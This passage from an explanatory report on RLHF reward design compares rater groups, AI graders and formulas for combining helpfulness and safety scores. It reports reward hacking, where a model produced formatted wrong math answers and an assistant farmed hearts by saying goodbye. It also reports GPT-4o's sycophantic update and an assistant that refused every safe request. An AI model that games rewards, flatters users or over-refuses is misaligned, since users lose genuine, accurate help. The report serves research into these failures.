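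*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests accuracy better because it compares AI graders with human judgements. Three newer graders judged 5,003 answer-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks, including HelpSteer2. Each grader judged every pair twice, once with one criterion per call and once with all of an answer's criteria in one call.

| AI grader | Cost, one criterion per call | Cost, all together | Verdicts that differed | Verdicts that changed on a rerun |
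|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | 22.6% | 12.1% |

The last column comes from repeating, unchanged, the requests that asked for all the criteria together, on about a tenth of the answers. More than half of the apparent interference in these graders could therefore be randomness. The rest appears to come from how the criteria were grouped, although the two main runs were eight days apart and the models may have changed in between.

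Judging one criterion at a time took 4.9 times as many requests as judging them all together, but cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini. Rao and Callison-Burch think the cost rose less than the number of requests mainly because a grader writes out its reasoning on every criterion either way. Providers also charge less for instructions that repeat from one request to the next. The cost rose less for DeepSeek, partly because different companies served its two runs.

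Separate calls cost more but weren't reliably more accurate. Only four of 27 comparisons between the two methods showed a clear difference. Judging everything together raised the accuracy of Luna and Gemini by about six points on learners' essays, but lowered Luna's by 5.3 points on long answers to everyday questions and Gemini's by 4.5 points on HelpSteer2. So the main reason to use separate calls is to stop one score from influencing another, which matters most to a developer who plans to change the weights.

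Training the grader may be a cheaper fix. The Peking University and Tencent researchers trained graders to give the same scores when judging all the criteria together as when judging each one separately. On the dataset with three criteria, this raised the share of answers for which Qwen3-32B gave identical scores both ways from 41% to 59%. Developers also have a financial reason to judge criteria together. The cheapest graders that Rao and Callison-Burch tested are specialized models that return only probabilities, and they take all the criteria in one request. Rao and Callison-Burch did not check whether those criteria interfere with each other.

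### Telling the rater to ignore safety

Separate calls won't help if the rater thinks a helpful answer must also be safe. The instructions have to specify what each score leaves out. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safe RLHF-V*, which extends *Safe RLHF* to models that handle images. They used GPT-4o to compare responses and told it to score helpfulness from 0 to 3 "without considering safety concerns". Under their instructions, a detailed and well-organized response should score fairly high even if it raises ethical problems, and a bare refusal should score 0.

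The instructions for harmlessness separate the two values less cleanly. The scale runs from −3 to 3, and a bare refusal gets 0. Scores of 2 and 3 go only to responses that explain at length why something is dangerous or guide the user towards something better. Such a response is usually also more helpful than a bare refusal, so the grader has to reward some helpful qualities when it scores safety, even though it has to ignore safety when it scores helpfulness. In the burglary example, C, the flat refusal, had the top safety score of 1.0. Under these rules it would get 0, the middle of the scale, and a refusal with advice about window locks would score higher on both safety and helpfulness.

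GPT-4o also gave both scores in the same call, so the instructions were the only safeguard against halo or interference. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked how to bypass the security measures in a picture. One response briefly named phishing, malware and software vulnerabilities. The other avoided the question and listed tips for staying secure. The grader rated the second response safer, which is reasonable, but also more helpful, even though it noted that the response didn't directly address the question. Halo may explain the helpfulness rating, or the grader may just have preferred the longer response.

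The helpfulness and safety preferences in *Safe RLHF-V* did differ, though. Trained on 5,000 comparisons, Ji and colleagues' helpfulness model predicted 82.2% of preferences correctly, while their safety model predicted 54.5%, barely better than guessing. With 30,000 comparisons, the figures were 86.3% and 80.4%. If the safety preferences had repeated the helpfulness ones, both models should have learned equally fast.

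### Which dimensions deserve their own rating?

A dimension deserves its own rating if answers differ on it, raters can agree about it, and the other scores don't already predict it. Safety has the strongest case for a separate rating because it conflicts with usefulness on the requests where the balance between them matters, and developers are likely to want to change that balance. It makes sense to rate safety in a separate call or with separate raters, and to define usefulness so that it doesn't include safety.

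A separate correctness rating is useful only if the rater checks the facts. HelpSteer2's ordinary raters gave correctness scores that mostly repeated their helpfulness scores, but a specialist, or an AI grader with reliable sources, could add information that the helpfulness scores lack.

Verbosity is almost unrelated to helpfulness, so rating it does add information. Wang and colleagues argue that predicting it separately keeps a reward model from scoring responses higher just for being longer. But the RewardBench comparison didn't show that benefit, and NVIDIA left verbosity out of its goodness score.

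Coherence has the weakest case for a separate score. Answers averaged 3.64 out of 4 in 2024, and models have improved a lot since, so scoring every answer for coherence would rarely change which answer ranks highest. Scores bunched together like this are also hard to learn much from. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test on HelpSteer2, guessing the same score for every answer matched 60.0% of the human scores, while the best of the three AI graders matched 54.6%.

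A model that starts out fluent can still become incoherent during training. Ji and colleagues found that badly chosen fixed weights on safety could make their models produce illogical text or even gibberish. A developer can catch this by checking a sample of answers during training, which takes much less work than rating every answer for coherence. Rating every answer makes more sense for small models or unusually long answers, where muddled writing is more likely.

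## Who should rate usefulness, and who should rate safety?

A person who asks how burglars choose houses knows better than any rater whether the answer was useful. A worried homeowner can tell whether she now knows which window to fix. A burglar can tell whether the answer helped him too, and he would probably rate answer A, the detailed one, very highly. The people he then robs never see the conversation, so they can't rate the answer's safety. The developer can choose from several groups of raters for each dimension, usefulness and safety.

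### What each group knows and wants

| Raters | What they can observe | What they gain or lose from the answer | Ratings they can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Whether the answer seemed to help with their own task | They get the help, but only some of the harm | Very many, from a small share of chats |
| Internal staff | The content policy, known attacks and patterns across many chats | Their employer profits from popular answers and suffers from scandals | Hundreds or thousands |
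| Hired raters | The text, and whatever their instructions tell them to check | Nothing beyond their pay | Tens or hundreds of thousands |
| Members of the public | How an answer looks to people like them | They may suffer harm from other people's chats | Thousands, in occasional studies |
| AI graders | The text, and any rules or references in the prompt | Nothing | One for every answer in training |

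Users of Meta's assistant can put a heart on a message, which Meta calls a Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 0.1% of messages get one, but Meta still had roughly 100,000 of them to train on. Studies of the public are much smaller. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues), 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models in late 2023. They earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, which comes to about £2 per conversation.

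Hired raters can supply more ratings, but they know little about the person asking. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which raters ranked answers to requests about self-harm. Some favoured answers that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. AI graders also know little about the person asking, and they show the halo effect described earlier.

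### The case for users and staff

A natural division is for users to rate usefulness and staff to rate safety. A hired rater judging a cover letter has to guess what the employer wants, while the user may find out. Users also bring their own questions, so nobody has to invent realistic prompts.

Safety is harder than usefulness to judge from inside one conversation. The harm may fall on a third party, as when an answer helps a burglar, or appear weeks later, when somebody acts on bad medical advice that had seemed reassuring. Some users also want the harmful answer. Staff have no personal use for it, and they can read many conversations, learn how attackers disguise their requests and apply the same content policy to every conversation.

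A finding in PRISM fits this argument. After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite model had done on qualities such as factuality, fluency and safety, and how much each quality had influenced their choice. Kirk and colleagues found that the two ratings correlated strongly for most qualities, but not for safety. Participants may have ignored safety when they chose, or most of the answers may have been safe enough that safety made no difference.

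An experiment at Meta came close to the proposed division. Han and colleagues trained one reward model on hearts from users, a second on hired raters' judgements of helpfulness and a third on expert raters' judgements of safety. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and tried three weights on hearts.

Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with users returning. When the share of hearts among a new user's first-day messages was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. These correlations may not be causal, because people who already like an assistant are likely both to send hearts and to return.

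The reward model for hearts sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the training data, but this barely helped. They relied on the safety reward to correct the bias, which would be the staff's job under the proposed division.

They then compared the three resulting assistants on about a million live prompts each.

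| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts at both higher weights, so the safety reward didn't fully offset the users' bias. The gain in hearts at the middle weight is uncertain because hearts are rare, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%.

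The last column shows how the assistant got some of its extra hearts. People often send a heart to close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. At the highest weight, the assistant sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

Hearts were a poor measure of usefulness. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and the main visible change was a more cheerful tone. The reward model was also bad at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. The case for user ratings depends on people reporting whether an answer helped them, but they may give a heart just because the answer was pleasant.

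### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for model behavior), and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

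Before the update's release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and so did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version while others keep the old one. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and released the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

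The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B tests were badly suited to catching this problem because thumbs ratings were one of their measures. If users reward agreement, a model trained on their ratings will also do well on a test that uses their ratings. Testing on different users wouldn't help much if those users also like agreement. The expert testers were a more independent check, and OpenAI later wrote that it should have listened to them more.

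OpenAI didn't publish the weights on the thumbs and primary signals or say what the primary signal measured. It also didn't estimate how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal, writing only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. The episode therefore doesn't prove that thumbs ratings alone make a model sycophantic, but it is stronger evidence that good user ratings can't show that a model is safe to release.

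Afterwards OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It still considered thumbs ratings often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A developer could therefore use thumbs-down ratings to find failures without rewarding the model for every thumbs-up.

### Do users notice when an answer harms them?

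A more recent Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), examined more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An AI classifier flagged conversations that could lead users to believe something false, to hand over a moral judgement or to hand over a personal decision. Users gave all three kinds a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

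The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave better ratings than average. Users who had acted against their own values on the assistant's advice, for example by sending a message it had written for them, gave much worse ratings. Some of that difference comes from the method, because the classifier often relied on expressions of regret to identify the second group. But it fits the idea that users lower their ratings only for harm they notice.

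Severe cases are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a standard Anthropic reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, had the same apparent bias as the users. They sampled 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgement. Picking the answers that the reward model scored highest didn't make this behaviour much more or less common.

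According to Sharma and colleagues, human feedback still played a central role in training as of January 2026, alongside synthetic data based on written principles. They warn that training reward models on user ratings could create bad incentives. One remedy they suggest is to learn from users' long-term outcomes. That would make user ratings a better measure of usefulness, but also slower to collect and scarcer.

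### Whose judgement do staff apply?

Staff have biases too. Their employer can expect a scandal if its assistant helps somebody make a poison, but probably not if it refuses to answer a nurse's question about overdoses, so staff have a reason to mark borderline answers too harshly. Commercial pressure can also push the other way, towards whatever keeps users happy, as it may have done when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update.

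Staff are also a small group with one employer, so their views are unlikely to match those of everyone an answer might affect. But users who leave ratings aren't representative either. Hearts on Meta's assistant are concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and emotional conversations. Even PRISM, which aimed for a diverse sample, recruited only English speakers, who were disproportionately White, Western and educated.

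More staff ratings would make these judgements more consistent but not more representative. If staff write their judgements down as rules, outsiders can at least inspect the rules and object to them, and an AI grader can apply them to every answer in training.

### Writing the rules down once

For OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, Mu and colleagues start with a content policy that defines unsafe requests involving erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A second policy states how the model should respond to each kind of request. The model should refuse a request for criminal advice briefly and without judging the user, decline a request about methods of self-harm with more sympathy, and answer a safe question about a sensitive subject in full.

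The researchers broke these policies into simple true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "criticizes the user" or "complies with at least part of the request". Rules then sort answers into classes by which statements are true. When the model should refuse a request, a polite refusal is ideal, a judgemental refusal is less good and complying is unacceptable.

An AI grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. Each statement has its own prompt, which should limit any halo effect. To write and test these prompts, the researchers labelled 518 answers. The largest grader matched their labels 93.6% of the time and the smallest only 43.8%, which is worse than chance.

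The grader's probabilities become a reward through a weighted sum, which OpenAI adds to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + (weight 1 × probability 1) + (weight 2 × probability 2) + …

The sum has about 20 terms, with a different set for each kind of response. OpenAI fits the weights automatically. For each training prompt, a language model writes four answers of known quality, such as one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer that complies. The fitting procedure then searches for weights that give each better answer a score at least one point higher than each worse one.

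Suppose the helpfulness model gives a harmful answer 2.0 and an ideal refusal 0.5, so the harmful answer leads by 1.5 points. Suppose also that the fitted weights are −3 for disallowed content and +1.5 for an ideal refusal. If the grader gives a 95% probability that the first answer contains disallowed content, that answer's total falls to 2.0 − 2.85 = −0.85. If the grader gives a 90% probability that the second is an ideal refusal, its total rises to 0.5 + 1.35 = 1.85. The refusal then leads by 2.7 points, which is more than the required margin.

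Mu and colleagues compared an assistant trained on helpfulness data alone, one trained with additional safety ratings from hired raters, and one trained with the rules. The hired raters had spent several months on similar work and knew the policies well. Even so, the first version trained on their ratings refused every safe request in the evaluation set. The ratings contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones, so the reward model had learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers added examples of bad refusals to correct this before making the comparison below.

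Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With hired raters' safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, which is twice their product divided by their sum. It is close to the ordinary average when the two are similar, and lower when they differ a lot. The rules gave the best balance, but the assistant trained on hired raters' data was the safest.

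The F1 scores make the helpfulness-only assistant look better than they should. About four in five of the prompts were requests it was supposed to answer, and the safety figure appears to include them. On 790 unsafe requests from real chats, only 69.3% of its answers were free of unsafe content, compared with 99.8% for the assistant trained on hired raters' data and 96.0% for the one trained with rules.

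On a public set of safe requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, the models answered 99.5%, 95.5% and 99.5% of requests, respectively. Combining the results on these two public sets in the same way gives F1 scores of 81.7, 97.6 and 97.7. By that measure, the rules and the hired raters did about equally well, though the rules led to fewer refusals and the raters to fewer unsafe answers.

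The rules have a clearer advantage in how little human-labelled data they need. When Mu and colleagues cut the hired raters' data to 518 answers, the number researchers had labelled for the rules, the resulting assistant did slightly worse on both safety and over-refusal. Rules are also easier to update. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* calls them a key component of its safety work and notes that existing human ratings can become outdated when a policy changes. With rules, the developer edits the prompts and refits the weights, which takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

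A mistake in the rules will affect every answer they cover, though, and the AI grader may add its own biases. The method also works best when staff can reduce the policy to statements that are easy to check. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already agreed on what counts as unsafe, and do not say who those people should be.

### Asking the public to write the criteria

OpenAI has also asked the public what an answer should contain. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries and gave them prompts on subjects where people's values differ, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, participants ranked four answers and then rated six criteria from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant that an answer should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant that it should avoid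 doing so, and the size of the number showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria.

After cleaning, OpenAI had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. An answer's score on a prompt is the sum of the contributions from all the criteria it meets, divided by the highest score achievable. Each contribution is

average rating × (number of people who rated the criterion)^(1/4)

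The fourth root gives criteria with more raters only a little more weight. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 6, it contributes 6 × 2 = 12 points. Participants didn't see the criteria other people wrote, so each written criterion has only one rater. If that person rates it 10, it contributes 10 points, almost as much as the criterion rated by 16 people.

The full lists often contain contradictions. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. On balance, participants wanted the assistant to state a clear moral objection but also to stay neutral and non-judgemental. OpenAI therefore made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. The short list for the manager's question left out both demands and kept others, such as a warning about the legal risks. A short list is easier to satisfy,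 but Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views in the sample.

To test the scores, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, individual raters preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores agreed with the raters' combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. Agreement with individuals was lower partly because the raters disagreed with each other, so no single score could match all of them.

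In CoVal, members of the public decide what should count in a good answer, rather than grading each answer as raters usually do, so a fairly small study can cover many later answers. Letting the public set the criteria could reduce a developer's control over the definition of safety. But OpenAI treats CoVal mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research, and stresses that the criteria aren't its own views. It warns that training on the scores without safeguards could amplify harmful criteria or teach a model to write answers that read like checklists.

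### When safety raters disagree

Trained raters and members of the public can give different safety ratings for good reasons, because trained raters follow guidelines on what counts as unsafe, while members of the public report what seems harmful to them. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of rating in a dataset of AI-generated images. Trained raters marked each image, together with its prompt, as safe or unsafe. Raters from 30 demographic groups, defined by ethnicity, age and gender, scored its harmfulness from 0 to 4.

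For each group, the researchers measured whether trained raters marked a larger share of images as unsafe at each step up the group's scale. Suppose that trained raters marked as unsafe 20% of the images that a group scored 1, 50% of those it scored 2 and 45% of those it scored 3. Trained raters were then more likely to mark an image unsafe if the group scored it 2 rather than 1, but not if the group scored it 3 rather than 2. The researchers also measured whether the group generally gave unsafe images higher scores than safe ones.

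When Mishra and colleagues used the trained raters as the standard, Latinx and East Asian groups did worst on the first measure but about as well as others on the second. When they used the rest of the crowd as the standard, Black groups did worst on both. A developer who dropped the raters who seemed least reliable would drop different people depending on the standard. The researchers suggest that the guidelines may cover harms to historically marginalized groups better than the crowd's collective judgement does.

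Some raters may disagree with others because they are less familiar with the content. In a second dataset, of 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity, raters aged 18 to 24 agreed most closely with the crowd. The comments came from websites where people of that age are the most active, so these raters may have recognized slang and styles of attack that older raters missed. Raters who considered religion important agreed less closely with the crowd, perhaps because they viewed harm differently or knew the sites less well.

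Mishra and colleagues recommend looking at the items on which a group differs from the standard. If the group seems to have a distinct view of harm, the developer can include those items when training the reward model and decide how much weight to give them. This takes much more work than averaging, and someone, often the developer's staff, still has to judge whether the group has noticed a problem or misunderstood the item.

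### Pooling several people's ratings

Several people may rate the same answer, even when the developer uses only one kind of rater for a dimension. Developers usually average these ratings, and sometimes adjust the average towards a typical result. For example, if four out of five raters call an answer harmful, the average is 80%. If raters call 30% of answers harmful on average, and the developer gives that figure a weight of 0.2, the adjusted estimate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 80% = 70%.

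Averaging ignores who gave each rating. If a rater who is usually harsh gives an answer a mild score, other people will probably like it. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small neural network could learn such patterns. Thirty-nine crowdworkers in Thailand answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. The network used some workers' answers to predict how a separate group of 19 had answered.

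The network's advantage over averaging was smaller on scales with fewer options. To make equally good predictions, the network needed 54% fewer people than averaging did on the original 11-point scale and about 44% fewer on a five-point scale. When the researchers reduced the answers to two options, it needed about 17 people to match the average of 18 people's ratings. A yes-or-no label discards most of the information about how harsh a rater is, which leaves the network little to learn from. Learned pooling should therefore help more with graded ratings of usefulness than with labels that mark an answer as safe or unsafe.

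The savings would probably be smaller in RLHF. When Kagrecha and colleagues changed the test to resemble reward model training, the saving on a five-point scale fell to 29%. The network also needs extra ratings to learn from. In the researchers' example, averaging 20 ratings for each of 10,000 items takes 200,000 ratings, while learned pooling takes 160,000, or 20% fewer. The example assumes the same people rate every item, which is unrealistic for a large project. The experiment also asked people about their own attitudes, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on ratings of AI answers.

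Even with better predictions of what people think, developers still have to decide what to do when people disagree. Suppose five people rate the harmfulness of two answers from 0 to 4. All five give the first answer a 2. Two give the second answer a 4, one gives it a 2 and two give it a 0. Both answers average 2, but the second may contain an insult that only two of the raters recognized. Averaging is often reasonable for usefulness, because an answer that helps most people is usually worth giving. But averaging safety ratings can hide a serious harm to a minority, so a developer should check answers with widely split safety ratings before averaging the ratings.

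## How do different formulas turn the scores into one reward?

The table shows the rewards that different formulas produce from the burglary scores. A is the detailed answer, B the general overview, C the flat refusal and D the rambling overview. The numbers are comparable only within a row, because the formulas use different scales.

| Formula | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
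| Average | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 | B |
| Threshold rule, prompt tagged as risky | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | C |
| Threshold rule, no tag | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | A |
| Threshold rule, no tag, higher threshold | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | B |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | B |
| Log-sigmoid sum | −1.82 | −0.72 | −2.41 | −2.00 | B |
| Sum with a utility curve for safety | 1.20 | 1.84 | 1.41 | 1.14 | B |

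B usually gets the highest reward, but the formulas differ on whether the dangerous answer ranks above the refusal. The order of these other answers matters because a model may not write anything like B during training, and the algorithm then reinforces the best of what it does write.

### Weighted sums

The simplest formula multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

reward = (weight 1 × coherence) + (weight 2 × usefulness) + (weight 3 × safety)

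With weights of one third each, this is the average. B gets the highest reward, and A ties with the refusal because it scores 0.8 higher on usefulness and 0.8 lower on safety.

The weights determine how much usefulness makes up for a given loss of safety. B is 0.5 more useful than the refusal and only 0.1 less safe, so the refusal wins only if safety counts more than five times as much as usefulness. A is 0.3 more useful than B but 0.7 less safe, so A wins only if usefulness counts more than 2.33 times as much as safety. B wins anywhere between those limits, so the developer has a lot of room for error on this question. Coherence doesn't affect the ranking of these three answers because they all score 0.9 on it. D can't win with any positive weights because B is at least as good on every dimension.

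Some reasonable compromises also can't get the highest weighted average, whatever the weights. Suppose B scored only 0.5 on both usefulness and safety. With equal weights on those two dimensions, A and the refusal would each average 0.55 and beat it. Moving weight towards usefulness would raise A's average, and moving it towards safety would raise the refusal's, so one of them would always beat B.

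*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether changing the weights changes what a model writes. The researchers trained a small language model, T5-large, to answer questions from supplied passages. They used three reward models. The relevance model detected irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, the second detected factual errors, and the third scored whether the answer was complete. They fixed the weights at 0.5 for factual accuracy and 0.3 for completeness, and tried three weights for relevance.

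| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 74.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 98.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 109.6 |

Relevance and factual accuracy are the shares of the text that the reward models judged free of errors. Raising the weight on relevance made answers more relevant but also shorter, less complete and less accurate, even though the weight on accuracy stayed the same. The researchers think the relevance model penalized background information, so the assistant answered more directly and relied less on the passages. They read 30 examples, and 24 fitted this pattern.

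The weights also don't show how much each score contributes to the reward. The relevance model scored each clause-sized piece of text +1 or −1, while the accuracy model scored each sentence. An error-free answer with three sentences and eight pieces would earn 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 for relevance and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for accuracy, although accuracy has the larger weight. HelpSteer2's coherence weight was misleading because the coherence scores hardly varied.

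Wu, Hu and colleagues also trained a model on the same workers' overall preferences. When the workers compared the two models directly on overall quality, they preferred the one with three rewards in 30.5% of cases and the other in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. The advantage is small, but the comparison used the same kind of judgement that the other model was trained on.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) gives a safety example. Asked for an explicit sex scene, a model trained with weights of 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness refused in one sentence. With equal weights, the model still refused but offered to write a romantic scene instead. On a harmless question about a relationship, both versions gave much the same advice in a different tone. These are selected examples. Weights also don't always work as intended. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model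 Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the syntax score was lower after syntax was given 60% of the weight, at 0.662 compared with 0.926.

### Easy points in a sum

Different sets of scores can add up to the same total, and the learning algorithm receives only the total. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) show how training on the total can go wrong even when every score is accurate. They trained models on mathematics problems with up to one point each for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. In one run, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 within five training steps, while the score for correct answers fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

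After training with equal weights, Qwen3-4B averaged 37.5% accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems, down from 55.9% before training. The model had learned to produce short, neatly formatted wrong answers, which earned two points out of three. Once most of its answers were like this, few correct ones remained to reinforce.

Yuan and colleagues fixed this by changing the weights during training. Their method raises the weight on any dimension that is behind the others, unstable or no longer improving, and lowers it on dimensions that are already doing well. Compared with equal weights, accuracy rose to 60.7%, but correct formatting fell from 94.4% to 70.2%. For mathematics, the gain in accuracy is clearly worth the loss in formatting. The method is less attractive for usefulness and safety, because the weights would depend on the progress of training instead of the developer's view of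 how much each value matters.

Weights can also change within a conversation. *SocialRL* (2026) used six reward dimensions to train a model for social tasks, giving different ones more weight at different stages. The model reached its goal in 63.3% of conversations, compared with 58.7% when all six weights were equal throughout.

### Llama 2's threshold rule

Meta's formula for Llama 2-Chat doesn't add usefulness and safety at all. As Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *LLAMA 2*, it uses one score or the other:

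- If the prompt has a risk tag, or the answer's safety score is below 0.15, the reward is the safety score.
- Otherwise, the reward is the helpfulness score.

Meta tagged the prompts in its training data that might lead to unsafe answers. If the burglary question has a tag, the refusal wins with its perfect safety score, and B ties with D because neither usefulness nor coherence counts. If it has no tag, A wins because its safety score of 0.2 clears the threshold, so only usefulness counts. If the threshold were 0.3 and the question had no tag, A's reward would be its safety score of 0.2 instead of its usefulness score of 0.9, and B would win.

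The rule can still rank a dangerous answer above a refusal, because replacing a score lowers the reward less than subtracting a large penalty would. With the higher threshold, A's reward is its safety score of 0.2 and the refusal's is its usefulness score of 0.1, so A ranks higher.

A threshold also depends on the reward model giving unsafe answers low scores. On Meta's safety test data, the threshold of 0.15 had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so 89% of the answers below it were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers were below it. If their prompts had no tag, the other 45% would earn whatever the helpfulness model gave them, so the formula relied heavily on the tags. A higher threshold would have caught more unsafe answers, but also more safe ones.

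The burglary example probably exaggerates the pull towards refusal on tagged prompts. Touvron and colleagues found that including helpfulness data in the safety model's training helped it choose between two safe answers. The real safety model may therefore have scored an overview somewhat higher for being useful.

Before training, Meta converted the chosen score p, which ran from 0 to 1, with the logit function, log(p / (1 − p)). It then standardized the results to keep training stable and balance the reward against the drift penalty. These steps preserve the ranking of answers but change the gaps between their scores. Before standardization, a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.41 points, while a rise from 0.89 to 0.99 adds 2.50. Training therefore strongly rewarded making good scores nearly perfect.

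More recent work still switches between rewards depending on the prompt. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses a moderation tool to score answers to harmful prompts, and a general preference model for harmless and ambiguous ones. It reports that this balances safety and refusal better than using one preference reward for all prompts. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also uses separate formulas for harmful and benign prompts. On harmful prompts, one part of the reward is higher if the model's written reasoning recognizes the danger early, and zero if it never does.

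### Taking the lowest score

The reward can also be the lowest of the three scores. B then wins with 0.6, and no amount of usefulness can make up for A's 0.2 on safety. The refusal comes last, though, because its 0.1 for usefulness is even lower. The minimum treats a useless answer and a dangerous one as equally bad if their lowest scores are equal. A developer who disagrees has to change the scales, for example by giving a polite refusal at least 0.3 for usefulness.

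The minimum also doesn't reward improvement in any dimension except the weakest. B's safety could fall from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing its reward.

*FACES* (2026), a project on emotional-support conversations, compared formulas by using each one to rank the same candidate answers, which had been scored on five dimensions. The top quarter under the average included 11 critical failures (2.4%). There were none in the top quarter under the minimum or under the geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root. But the minimum's top quarter scored slightly lower than the average's on support strategy (0.314 against 0.325) and outcome (0.311 against 0.328). The researchers didn't train a model with each formula for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether a model would have learned to exploit the average.

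A developer can also choose something between the average and the minimum. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula that includes both as extremes:

reward = −β × log(average of e^(−score/β))

The result is close to the average when β is very large and close to the minimum when β is near zero. At β = 0.1, the burglary answers get 0.31, 0.70, 0.21 and 0.40, which ranks them in the same order as the minimum does. Hahami and colleagues derived the formula for a different problem, in which a developer is unsure what reward an answer deserves, perhaps because several reward models disagree. The arithmetic works for any set of scores, but their argument doesn't establish that a developer should combine usefulness and safety this way.

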